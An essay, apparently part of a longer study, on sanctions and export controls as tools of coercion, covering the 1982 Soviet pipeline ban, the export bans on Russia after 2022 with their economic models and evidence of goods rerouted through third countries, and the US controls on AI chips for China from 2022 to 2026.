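John Brown was in the worst position. If it cancelled, its turbine business would go bankrupt and 1,700 people would lose their jobs, but if it delivered, Washington could cut off the General Electric components that went into every turbine it made. The CIA thought most of the firms would probably have obeyed the United States if their governments had not intervened, so the threat to the firms was credible. It failed because Washington had no comparable leverage over the governments. For the same reason, Washington later needed Dutch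 and Japanese consent for controls on lithography machines.

Dresser Industries of Dallas told its French subsidiary to stop work on 21 compressors, but the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services under a 1959 law, and a freighter left Le Havre with the first three. As threatened, Washington cut off Dresser France and another French supplier, Creusot-Loire, from all American goods and technology. By the end of August four senior officials were urging Reagan to soften the penalties, and in September he confined them to oil and gas equipment. The penalties did not stop the deliveries. The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982) described six John Brown turbines leaving Glasgow on a Soviet ship. Italian and West German shipments also went ahead.

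The United States risked retaliation from its allies. The European Community's incoming ambassador to Washington had drawn up a list of possible countermeasures, including duties on American farm exports, and France had its own list. Such duties would have hurt the farmers Reagan had been careful to spare by letting grain sales to the Soviet Union continue. He said in July that farmers would not "bear alone the burdens" of his policy (Reagan Library, 1982). France's foreign minister, quoted in Shagina's *A tale of two pipelines*, accused the United States of something close to "economic warfare on her allies". The CIA also expected American firms to lose markets to European and Japanese companies that copied their equipment.

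### How long a delay?

Official and expert estimates of the delay ran from almost nothing to two years. The administration said up to two years, while Stern thought up to a year if the Americans were as uncooperative as possible. The CIA expected the first gas to arrive on time in late 1984 through spare capacity in older pipelines, and the new line to reach nearly full volume in 1987, about a year late. The agency had commented earlier that the compressors might arrive one or two years late, but that harsh conditions would delay construction for just as long. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee that the ban by itself was unlikely to cause a significant delay. Ernst (1982), the intelligence officer for economics, objected in a memo, *Some Perspectives on the Pipeline*, that people who demanded a precise figure were ignoring how many options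 the Soviet Union had.

A year looks like a reasonable upper estimate, but Reagan lifted the ban too soon for anyone to check it. If deliveries had built up more slowly, the Soviet Union might have lost about $1.5 billion a year in export earnings for a year or two. In the extreme case, with no Western compressor equipment, it would have had to take equipment from its domestic pipelines and could have lost about 5 per cent of its planned gas output in 1985. It was also working on a substitute, and in September a Leningrad factory reportedly assembled its first turbine as powerful as the General Electric model. The CIA doubted that this could solve the problem quickly, because Soviet turbines needed major overhauls far more often than Western ones.

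### Trading the ban to the allies

Reagan's stated aim was coercion. When he extended the ban in June, he said its purpose was reconciliation in Poland and that too little had changed there for him to respond with "positive, reciprocal measures" (Reagan Library, 1982). But some of his advisers also wanted denial. In a May memo, *Pipeline Sanctions* (CIA, 1982), CIA director William Casey argued for keeping the sanctions because repression in Poland was getting worse and because the pipeline would earn Moscow $15 billion to $20 billion between 1985 and 1990. The second reason would still have applied after any compromise in Poland, so the Soviet government could not be sure that a concession would end the ban.

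Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November 1982 in exchange for promises from his allies. He announced in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982) that they had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to tighten controls on strategic goods and to coordinate export credit. Four days earlier, he had called the deal "more effective than our pipe line sanctions" in his diary (Reagan Foundation, *Diary Entry*, 1982). The pause applied only to new purchases, so the contracts behind the pipeline survived. Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of that day's New York Times, noted that France denied being a party to the agreement.

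Martial law was still in force in Poland. Reporters asked Reagan whether he had caved in to the Europeans and whether his decision was linked to the release of Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa. He answered no to both questions, according to the transcript in the Reagan Library (1982).

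## Russia from 2022: export bans chosen product by product

The pipeline ban was partly effective because General Electric made most of the turbine rotors, but a French firm could make some too, which left a gap. After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a much larger coalition, including the European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan, tried to leave fewer gaps. It restricted exports to Russia product by product, using customs codes that divide world trade into about 5,000 categories. In *On the Design of Effective Sanctions*, Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim (2024) worked out which of these bans would hurt Russia most.

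The package as a whole was broad. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade sanctions*, put the banned exports at 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war import value. But each ban applied to one kind of good, so the episode shows which bans hurt Russia and which failed to keep goods out. The coalition also drew up a shorter list, much closer to a narrow measure, of 50 "common high priority" goods that Russia needs for weapons, including chips and computer-controlled machine tools.

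### Why the last few suppliers matter most

Trade economists often assume that buyers of a product such as ball bearings can replace one country's version with another's, but not perfectly. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do so. If σ is 3 and the price of one country's version rises by 1 per cent relative to the others, its sales volume falls by about 3 per cent relative to theirs.

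Now suppose that suppliers with a share s of the market stop selling, and that the rest keep their prices unchanged. The cost of getting the same use out of the product is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 3, this is 1 divided by the square root of the share that remains. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for σ = 9.2, the median in the data that Hausmann, Schetter and Yıldırım (2023) used in a draft of their study.

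| Market share cut off | Share left | Cost multiplied by, if σ = 3 | Cost multiplied by, if σ = 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 1.8 |

Each time the remaining share of the market halves, the cost rises by the same proportion, which is 41 per cent if σ is 3. Cutting off the first 50 per cent of the market therefore raises the cost by 41 per cent, and so does increasing the share cut off from 98 to 99 per cent.

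A unilateral ban can therefore do serious damage only where one country is close to being the sole supplier. A country with half the market can raise the target's cost by 41 per cent on its own, while a coalition with 99 per cent can raise it tenfold. If a supplier with 9 per cent of the market stays out of that coalition, the cost rises only about threefold. In 2019 the United States supplied only about 2 per cent of Russia's imports, so across most goods an American ban alone would have achieved almost nothing.

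A chokepoint needs a low σ as well as a dominant supplier, because a large market share gives the sender little leverage if buyers can easily switch to substitutes. The 1980 grain embargo had this weakness, since Argentine maize feeds cattle as well as American maize does. The median product in the table has it to a lesser degree, since even a 99 per cent cut-off does not double the product's cost.

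### The criterion

To turn a higher input cost into a loss for the whole economy, Hausmann and colleagues derived this approximation:

loss ≈ λ × [c + ½(1 − θ)c²], where c = −ln(1 − s) ÷ (σ − 1)

- **Loss** is the fall in Russia's output, as a fraction of the total.
- **λ** is Russia's spending on the product, imported and home-made, divided by its GDP.
- **s** is the coalition's share of that spending before the ban.
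- **σ** is the elasticity of substitution between different countries' versions of the product.
- **θ** is the elasticity of substitution between this product and the other inputs that firms use. The study sets it at 1 for consumer goods and 0.2 for everything else, because a factory that runs short of valves cannot make do with extra steel.
- **c** is the natural logarithm of the cost multiple in the table.

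(The draft's main statement of the formula leaves out the ½ that appears in its own derivation. This changes the size of the second term but not the argument.)

The first term measures the loss from a small rise in an input's price, which is proportional to how much the country spends on that input. The second term matters for large shocks. When firms cannot do without an input, they spend more on it as its price rises, so λ grows and each further increase does more harm. The loss therefore accelerates as the coalition's share s rises, both because c rises ever faster as s approaches 1 and because the c² term magnifies the effect for producers' inputs.

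Suppose Russia spends 0.1 per cent of its GDP on an industrial input with σ = 3 and θ = 0.2. By the formula, an export ban by a coalition with half the market would reduce Russia's output by about 0.04 per cent. With 90 per cent of the market the loss would be 0.17 per cent, and with 99 per cent it would be 0.44 per cent, more than four times what Russia spends on the input. Raising the coalition's share from 90 to 99 per cent adds far more damage than the first 50 per cent does. The coalition's lost sales only double when its share rises from 50 to 99 per cent, so each dollar of exports it gives up does nearly six times as much harm.

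Hausmann and colleagues used the formula to rank products in two ways. Ranking by total damage put mid-sized petrol cars first and medicines second, largely because Russia bought so many of them, though the EU deliberately spared medicines. No microchips made the top twenty. The formula measures lost output, so it cannot identify which bans would stop missile production. The second ranking divides the damage by the value of the exports the coalition gives up. This removes λ and favours goods that the coalition dominates and Russia cannot easily replace.

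By mid-October 2022 the EU, the United States or both had restricted about 44 per cent of all product categories. The restrictions tended to cover goods that Russia bought in large amounts, but they were not systematically related to the second ranking. More than half of the restricted products were on only the EU list or only the US list, which is a serious mistake if the last suppliers matter most.

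### A hundred to one

The study then fed the bans into a larger model of world trade. The proportional loss was typically about 100 times larger for Russia than for the countries imposing the sanctions. Hausmann and colleagues estimate that better coordination and targeting could have raised Russia's loss by about 80 per cent at little or no extra cost to the coalition. The draft put this gain at 60 per cent and gave the following losses:

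| Export bans | Russia's loss |
|---|---|
| EU and US lists as they stood in October 2022 | 0.5% |
| Whole coalition adopts the US list | 0.8% |
| Whole coalition adopts the EU list | 0.9% |
| Whole coalition bans the top-ranked goods, up to the same value of trade as the EU list | 1.2% |
| The same, with 50 per cent more trade banned | 1.7% |

The coalition's own loss came to about 0.01 per cent in every row. Russia's percentage loss was so much larger partly because the EU supplied 40 per cent of Russia's imports, while less than 2 per cent of EU members' exports went to Russia, and partly because the coalition's economy is much larger. In dollars, Russia lost at least twice as much as the coalition, and more than five times as much under the best-chosen bans. The Baltic states, which traded more with Russia, lost proportionally more than their partners, but still less than a tenth of what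 Russia did.

A ban can hurt Russia many times more than it hurts the sender and still do Russia little damage. Even the harshest package in the table costs Russia less than 2 per cent of its output, which is unlikely to stop a government that has already chosen a major war. In terms of the first section's example, these bans are credible but too weak.

The ratio also covers only the sender's direct cost. The model leaves out retaliation, to which the EU was exposed because it had been buying about 40 per cent of its imported gas from Russia. It assumes that the coalition enforces every ban perfectly, that no banned goods reach Russia through third countries, and that the remaining suppliers do not raise their prices. Its elasticities come partly from small price changes, so it may overstate how easily Russia could replace what it lost in a large cut-off. It can also miss bottlenecks, where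 one missing part stops a whole production chain.

The cost formula needs a further correction for durable equipment, because a buyer can keep using what it already owns. The draft multiplies the exponent in the formula by the weight of new purchases in the services the equipment provides. If that weight is 0.1 (an invented figure), a ban that makes new machines ten times as expensive raises the cost of machine services by only 26 per cent in the short run. A ban on machine tools should therefore take longer to hurt than a ban on parts that a factory uses up every day.

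Two papers from 2026 test the same mechanism with different models. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates a complete break in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs among 80 economies. In the median pair, one side inflicted more than four times the proportional loss it suffered, and only about one pair in seven was close to balanced. The United States was stronger than all 79 of its partners, and China was stronger than all of its partners except the United States. Lopsided losses are therefore normal in these simulations, but a larger economy is more powerful mainly because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of its total. This suggests that much of the hundred-to-one ratio reflects the coalition's size.

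*How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil, 2026) comes closer to testing narrow measures. It simulates cutting off one foreign industry at a time from India and ranks more than 3,500 of them by the damage. Nearly all of the top twenty were in fossil fuels, mining or related early stages of production, led by Saudi and Emirati oil and gas. The damage is therefore concentrated in a few inputs, as advocates of narrow measures expect, but the trade in oil and gas is large. Neither model can test narrow measures on chips, because their data combine whole industries and don't show specialised components separately.

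### Chips and machine tools kept arriving

Egorov and colleagues measured the bans' effects by comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion, using Russian customs records and company accounts. Direct imports of the sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned their export fell by 55 per cent. Russia then bought more through third countries, so total imports of these goods were down by only 27 per cent through 2023. Firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 per cent of their output, and competitors did not make up the difference. Firms in the military supply chain suffered similar declines. These losses count as partial denial.

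The record for the 50 high-priority goods is worse. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) of KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, began with the sales to Russia that other countries reported. From those figures they concluded in April, in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, that Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. Direct sales from the coalition had almost vanished, and China supplied about 75 per cent of the remaining imports.

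In October, KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) revised this account by adding records of individual import transactions. It found that Russia's imports of high-priority goods in 2023 may have matched or even exceeded the pre-war level, before falling in 2024. Hong Kong accounts for much of the gap between reported and estimated trade. Its reported sales to Russia had more than halved, but its true sales may have roughly doubled. Microelectronics is the only category in which the estimates stayed consistently above the pre-war level. The estimates of missing trade are in dollars, about $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China, so higher prices may explain part of the apparent recovery. Even so, chips, which were at the top of the coalition's list, seem to have got through better than anything else on it.

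Chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, and many of those reaching Russia through Hong Kong are probably Western products. The trade includes processors used for AI. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Russia has bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips since the invasion began (cited in RBC-Ukraine, *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*). That is small by the standards of AI data centres, and smuggling to China is a bigger problem for American chip controls.

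Before the war, nearly all of Russia's computer-controlled machine tools came from the coalition, which includes the world's best producers. Russia then turned to China, and machine tools are the only group of high-priority goods whose imports rose in the official statistics, according to the July edition of the tracker by Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026). Some of the machines from China were foreign designs. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, found that Japan's Tsugami was the leading Western, Japanese or South Korean brand of metalworking equipment exported from China to Russia in 2023 and 2024. Tsugami's shipments had grown about 150-fold since 2021.

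For industrial machinery more broadly, customs records obtained by The Insider show imports rising from over $9 billion in 2021 to over $11 billion in 2023, then falling by about half in 2024. It is hard to tell how much of that fall is real and how much is trade that no longer appears in the records. Some supplies did not have to be rerouted. In November 2026, *Down the loophole* (Panov 2026) identified 27 European companies whose subsidiaries still supplied Russia's military industry with goods such as lubricants, tools and machining centres.

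### What the detour cost

Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that Russia paid more for sanctioned goods, often drastically more, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. Fortune (2025) reported from the same research that the median price Russia paid China for sanctioned products rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other countries' exports. China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76 per cent in value while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so the average price doubled.

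The mark-up was higher for high-priority goods. By 2025 Russia was paying China about 300 per cent more for them than China's other customers did. But across all suppliers, Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia had paid less than 50 per cent above the world price for most of the war. The second figure is probably the better measure of how much the controls raised Russia's costs. Both figures are sensitive to method, because trade data contain many odd prices.

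Chinese sellers could charge this mark-up because they knew that Russia had few alternatives. The targeting model assumes that the remaining suppliers keep their prices unchanged, so it leaves out this way in which bans hurt the target, as well as the smuggling that makes them hurt less. However, a higher price does not stop an army from buying parts it badly needs. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that non-sanctioning countries fully replaced a third of sanctioned products but two thirds of strategic ones. Russia apparently put the most effort into replacing the goods that mattered most to it.

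The coalition had some success in stopping restricted goods from reaching Russia through third countries. In December 2023 the United States authorised secondary sanctions, which are penalties on third parties that deal with the target, against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. In July 2024 the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to Indian banks with a thinly veiled threat. India's reported sales of electronic components and similar goods to Russia shot up that summer, reaching $137 million in August, but had fallen to $7 million by September. Some of the trade may have moved to less visible routes, but the threat still looks like one that worked and cost the United States little, because the banks had much more to lose from American penalties than from giving up Russian business. The firms building the Soviet pipeline faced a similar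 choice in 1982, until their own governments ordered them to deliver.

China is too big to treat this way. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) estimates that China provides close to 60 per cent of Russia's imports. It proposes that the EU offer China better access to its market if China verifiably stops military-related supplies, and threaten costs if it does not. The EU bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025, so it has leverage, but it would be threatening a broad measure against a second major power. The proposal includes stockpiles and compensation for member states that Chinese retaliation would hit, so a coalition that starts with narrow bans can still face the kind of costs that those bans were meant to avoid.

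Russia's new dependence on China also carries risks. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China imposed export controls on components Russia uses to build and operate its Shahed attack drones. Beijing can now restrict Russia's drone production more effectively than the Western coalition could.

By late 2026 the bans had failed to coerce Russia into withdrawing, and the war was still going on. The American government had said at the outset that its controls would restrict Russia's access to technology, "atrophying its industrial base". The bans partly achieved this aim of denial by raising Russia's costs and cutting the output of firms that depended on the banned goods.

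### The same bans as a threat

Western governments warned Russia in late 2021 that an invasion would bring severe sanctions, but only in general terms. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) simulates what might have happened if the coalition had credibly announced in 2021 that an invasion would trigger the export bans it later imposed.

In their model Russia and Ukraine can settle their dispute through a transfer from one to the other, or fight. Each leader knows his own cost of war but not the other's, and misreports it to get a better deal. War breaks out when the two claims leave no room for a settlement. The more the two countries together stand to lose by fighting, the less often this happens:

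chance of peace = (combined cost of war ÷ η)², up to a maximum of 1

A country's cost of war is the consumption it would lose by fighting, which the authors estimated from casualties, physical damage and lost trade. η stands for how uncertain the situation is. They set it so that peace was certain in 1995, just after Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up nuclear weapons.

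In the model, the chance of peace in 2021 is 94 per cent without new threats. Threatening the 2022 bans raises it to 97.5 per cent, and threatening the longer 2024 list to nearly 100 per cent. If the coalition imposes the same bans whether or not Russia invades, the chance of peace falls slightly, because Russia would already have lost its Western trade and would have less to lose by going to war. Mayer and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, the sanctions that followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014 did little to prevent the larger invasion.

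The study's comparison of conditional and unconditional bans is its most useful part, and it depends little on the exact numbers. A ban deters only if the target can avoid it by behaving differently. Once Russia had invaded, the coalition could no longer use the bans to prevent the war, only to weaken Russia or to bargain over ending it. As with the Soviet pipeline, trying to weaken the target makes bargaining harder.

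The claim that the 2024 package could have prevented the war is much weaker. In the formula, a 94 per cent chance of peace means the combined cost of war was only about 3 per cent below the level that guarantees peace, so a modest extra cost would make peace almost certain. This result follows largely from the assumption that peace was certain in 1995. The cost estimates also come from the long war that actually happened. If the Kremlin expected a quick victory, it would have expected smaller losses, and the threat would have deterred it less.

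The simulation also assumes that the target believes the threat, which was the point most in doubt in the second section. It does not model whether European governments would have risked their gas supply, or whether Moscow would have expected them to. The hundred-to-one ratio makes the threat more credible, since the export bans themselves would have cost the senders little, but Moscow had reason to doubt that the coalition would hold together once Russia retaliated.

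But advance notice also gives the target time to stockpile. Russia's imports of high-priority chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million in December of that year, which Risinger and colleagues read as an apparent attempt to stockpile before the invasion. A detailed list published in 2021 would have shown Russian buyers exactly which products to buy early, and the simulation does not account for that.

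## Advanced AI chips and China, 2022–2026

American controls on AI chips for China are a better test of a narrow measure on a chokepoint than the bans on exports to Russia. Those bans covered thousands of products, and Russia found other sellers for many of them, whereas the chip controls cover one type of product in a market that Nvidia dominates. The chip controls began in October 2022, long enough ago to judge what they cost the United States and how much they hurt China. Washington has also tightened and loosened them several times, which affects how credible its next threat is.

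### Four years of moving limits

Before October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had mostly restricted sales to named Chinese buyers, such as the telecoms company Huawei. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, to export certain chips to anyone in China. The rule covered any chip that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips.

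BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 limit was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, and Nvidia's A100 was just over it.

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and then the H800, a similarly modified version of its faster H100. Both were legal to sell to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model behind R1, the system that alarmed American investors in January 2025. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection limit, so that computing power alone was enough to trigger the ban, and added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area. The new rules covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just below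 2,400, another of the new thresholds.

The makers' published specifications show how the main chips compare:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Legal until April 2025, licences from August 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
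| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Restricted |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its memory. It matters most for inference, which means running a finished model for users. The H20 was weak at training models, but it was good at inference because its memory was faster than the H100's.

According to Nvidia (2025), the government told the company on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence too. In July the government changed its mind, and in August it granted licences and asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. But by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. They had also put antitrust pressure on Nvidia and, as Fortune (2025) reported that month, were asking whether obeying American export controls discriminated against Chinese customers. Nvidia earned only about $60 million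 under the H20 licences. Fortune (2025) described its sales of data-centre chips to China in the quarter to October 2025 as "essentially nil".

After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump went much further, saying in December that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. That chip has almost seven times the TPP of the one his administration had stopped from being sold to China in April.

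### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if they go from the United States to users in China or Macau. The limits sit just above AMD's MI325X. An applicant also has to meet these conditions:

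- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced kind for American users.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sale breaks none of the existing bans on military uses and listed buyers.
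- The buyer will screen its own customers, to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the applicant will list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The first condition stops Nvidia from designing a new chip that just fits under the limit, as it did with the A800 and H20. The last condition also raises revenue for the US government. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and they incur a 25 per cent tariff on entry.

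*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. It also finds that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 16-bit calculations doubles about every 1.43 years. At that pace, a gap of 23.6 times equals about six and a half years of progress, and a gap of 3.54 times about two and a half. The conversion is rough, but it shows how much Washington conceded. The doubling rate also means that a limit becomes stricter over time if BIS leaves it unchanged, because the chips above it keep improving.

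### Licences, warehouses and a halt

In February 2026 the US government licensed small amounts of Nvidia's H200 chips for specific customers. By May it had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but MLex (2026) reported that Beijing had still not approved the imports. The first chips arrived in the summer, but Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Jensen Huang, the longtime chief executive, had resigned the week before,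 and American officials were asking who at Nvidia had overseen compliance with the export rules. The American or Chinese government could have caused the halt, or Nvidia may just have become cautious.

By then several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia's $2.4 billion cannot be payment for most of the chips in Hong Kong, since that would mean a price of $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. It is unclear who will bear the loss if the chips never enter mainland China.

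### What listing Chinese buyers cost their suppliers

The most careful estimate of the direct sender cost is for the older kind of control, lists of named buyers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happened when BIS added Chinese companies to its lists. It identifies their American suppliers from a database of business relationships and tracks how the suppliers' share prices moved after each announcement.

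To account for market-wide movements in share prices, the study used a standard model to predict each supplier's return from those movements, and subtracted this from the actual return. The difference, called the abnormal return, averaged −2.5 per cent over the twenty days after an announcement. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value and together they lost $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers.

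As well as their share prices, the suppliers' revenue, profits, employment and bank borrowing fell compared with those of similar firms, although their investment did not. The suppliers also gave up more trade than the law required, so a control that looks narrow in the regulations can be considerably broader in practice. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that suppliers became 50 to 75 per cent more likely to end a relationship with any customer in China, including those not on a list, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. They may have feared that other Chinese customers would pass restricted goods on, or that BIS would list those customers next. They did not make up for the lost trade with new customers in the United States or allied countries in the following three years.

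The $130 billion figure is a one-off fall in the companies' market value. It already includes the losses investors expected over many years, so adding lost sales to it would count the same money twice. It may also include fear of Chinese retaliation. Because the study covers bans on named buyers, it does not measure the cost of the country-wide chip rules.

### What the chip rules cost Nvidia

Nvidia's accounts are a better guide to the cost of those rules. The April 2025 stop on H20 sales left the company with stock and purchase commitments for a chip it had designed for China, and it took a $4.5 billion charge. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and, as The Decoder reported, had to give up another $2.5 billion of planned shipments. Part of this loss came from BIS changing its thresholds. Each time BIS set one, Nvidia built a chip to fit under it, and that chip lost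 its market when the threshold moved.

Over a longer period the loss looks smaller. Nvidia's *Segment Information* gives its revenue from customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year, ending in January | China revenue | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

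Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the first full year after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, because the company could still sell the H20. It fell by $5.4 billion the year after, while Nvidia's total revenue rose by $85 billion. The China figures include chips for other uses, such as gaming, and chips that Chinese companies bought for use abroad, so they do not measure only sales of AI chips in China.

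Nvidia's revenue kept growing, reaching $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of it. Most of the growth came from American buyers. The share of revenue from customers based outside the United States fell from 42 per cent in the quarter to April 2025 to 22 per cent a year later.

Huang preferred to measure the cost of the controls by the sales Nvidia might have made. In August 2025 he said China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year if the company could offer competitive products there, which is far more than any recorded loss. That figure is realistic only if Beijing would have let Chinese companies spend that much on American chips, which the later history of the H200 makes doubtful, and if Nvidia could have made the extra chips. When factories are full, a chip that does not go to China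 is sold to someone else, so the company loses little money.

### ITIF's larger numbers

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Companies like these want to keep selling to China, and ITIF recommends keeping controls on chips to a minimum. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* starts from the $77 billion of chips of all kinds that American firms sold in China in 2024, and asks what would happen in the first year if they lost some or all of it:

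| Scenario | Share of China revenue lost | Lost revenue | Lost research spending | Fewer jobs in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing some Chinese buyers | 10% | $8 billion | $1 billion | 8,000 |
| Partial decoupling | 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion | 20,000 |
| Partial decoupling | 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion | 40,000 |
| Full decoupling | 100% | $77 billion | $14 billion | 80,000 |

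The model is mostly multiplication. ITIF chooses the share of revenue lost in each scenario, then assumes that research spending stays at 17.7 per cent of revenue and that jobs fall in line with sales. The table therefore shows how much is at stake in the Chinese market, but not which scenario a given rule would produce. ITIF itself says that full decoupling is hypothetical and that the actual controls are limited.

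The full-decoupling row is best read as the cost of a broad measure on chips, for comparison with a narrow one. A loss of $77 billion would be almost a quarter of the American industry's revenue. A ban on the most advanced AI chips affects a small part of that trade, in the segment where demand outside China has been growing fastest. Nvidia's revenue grew by more in its 2026 fiscal year than the whole American industry sold in China in 2024. That growth doesn't help a company such as Micron, a memory-chip maker. China banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023, and the company plans to stop supplying server chips in China.

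In 2024 the United States and China traded about $580 billion of goods, including about $143 billion of American exports. Nvidia's revenue from China in its 2025 fiscal year equalled about 4 per cent of the $580 billion, though most of its chips ship from Taiwan and never appear in American export figures.

The direct cost of the chip controls is therefore small for the American economy, as the argument for narrow measures predicts. But nearly all of it falls on a few companies, above all Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, which has a strong reason to lobby against the controls. Huang did so for months before Washington relaxed the H200 policy. A ban that costs the country little can be politically fragile if those who bear the cost are few, rich and well organised. American farmers had a similar effect on the grain embargo, though there were far more of them. China's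 retaliation imposed a separate cost, mostly through rare earths, which a later section covers.

### How short of chips is China?

No one publishes a reliable count of China's AI chips, and Chinese companies have good reasons not to disclose how many they have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a minority of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but missing data alone cannot explain so large a gap.

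China's own production did not come close to filling the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official who favours the controls, forecast that Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, would fall relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 per cent in 2025 to about 2 per cent in 2027. Both men had a stake in showing that the policy was working. Still, there were three times as many H200s waiting in Hong Kong in late 2026 as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. The main obstacle to making more chips in China is the manufacturing equipment, which is under separate controls.

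Smuggling has reduced the shortage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the scale of smuggling. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after H20 sales stopped.

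Nvidia's Singapore revenue, which people have used as evidence of smuggling, is probably misleading. Revenue from customers invoiced there rose by 80 per cent to $10.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025, and almost none of the products stay in Singapore. But Nvidia said that American customers accounted for 99 per cent of the controlled data-centre revenue it billed to Singapore (Fortune, 2025).

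In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including one executive, on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the alleged conspirators fooled inspectors by replacing servers they had already shipped with dummies bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant reportedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, but note that BIS can't make many such visits because it has a small budget and outdated technology.

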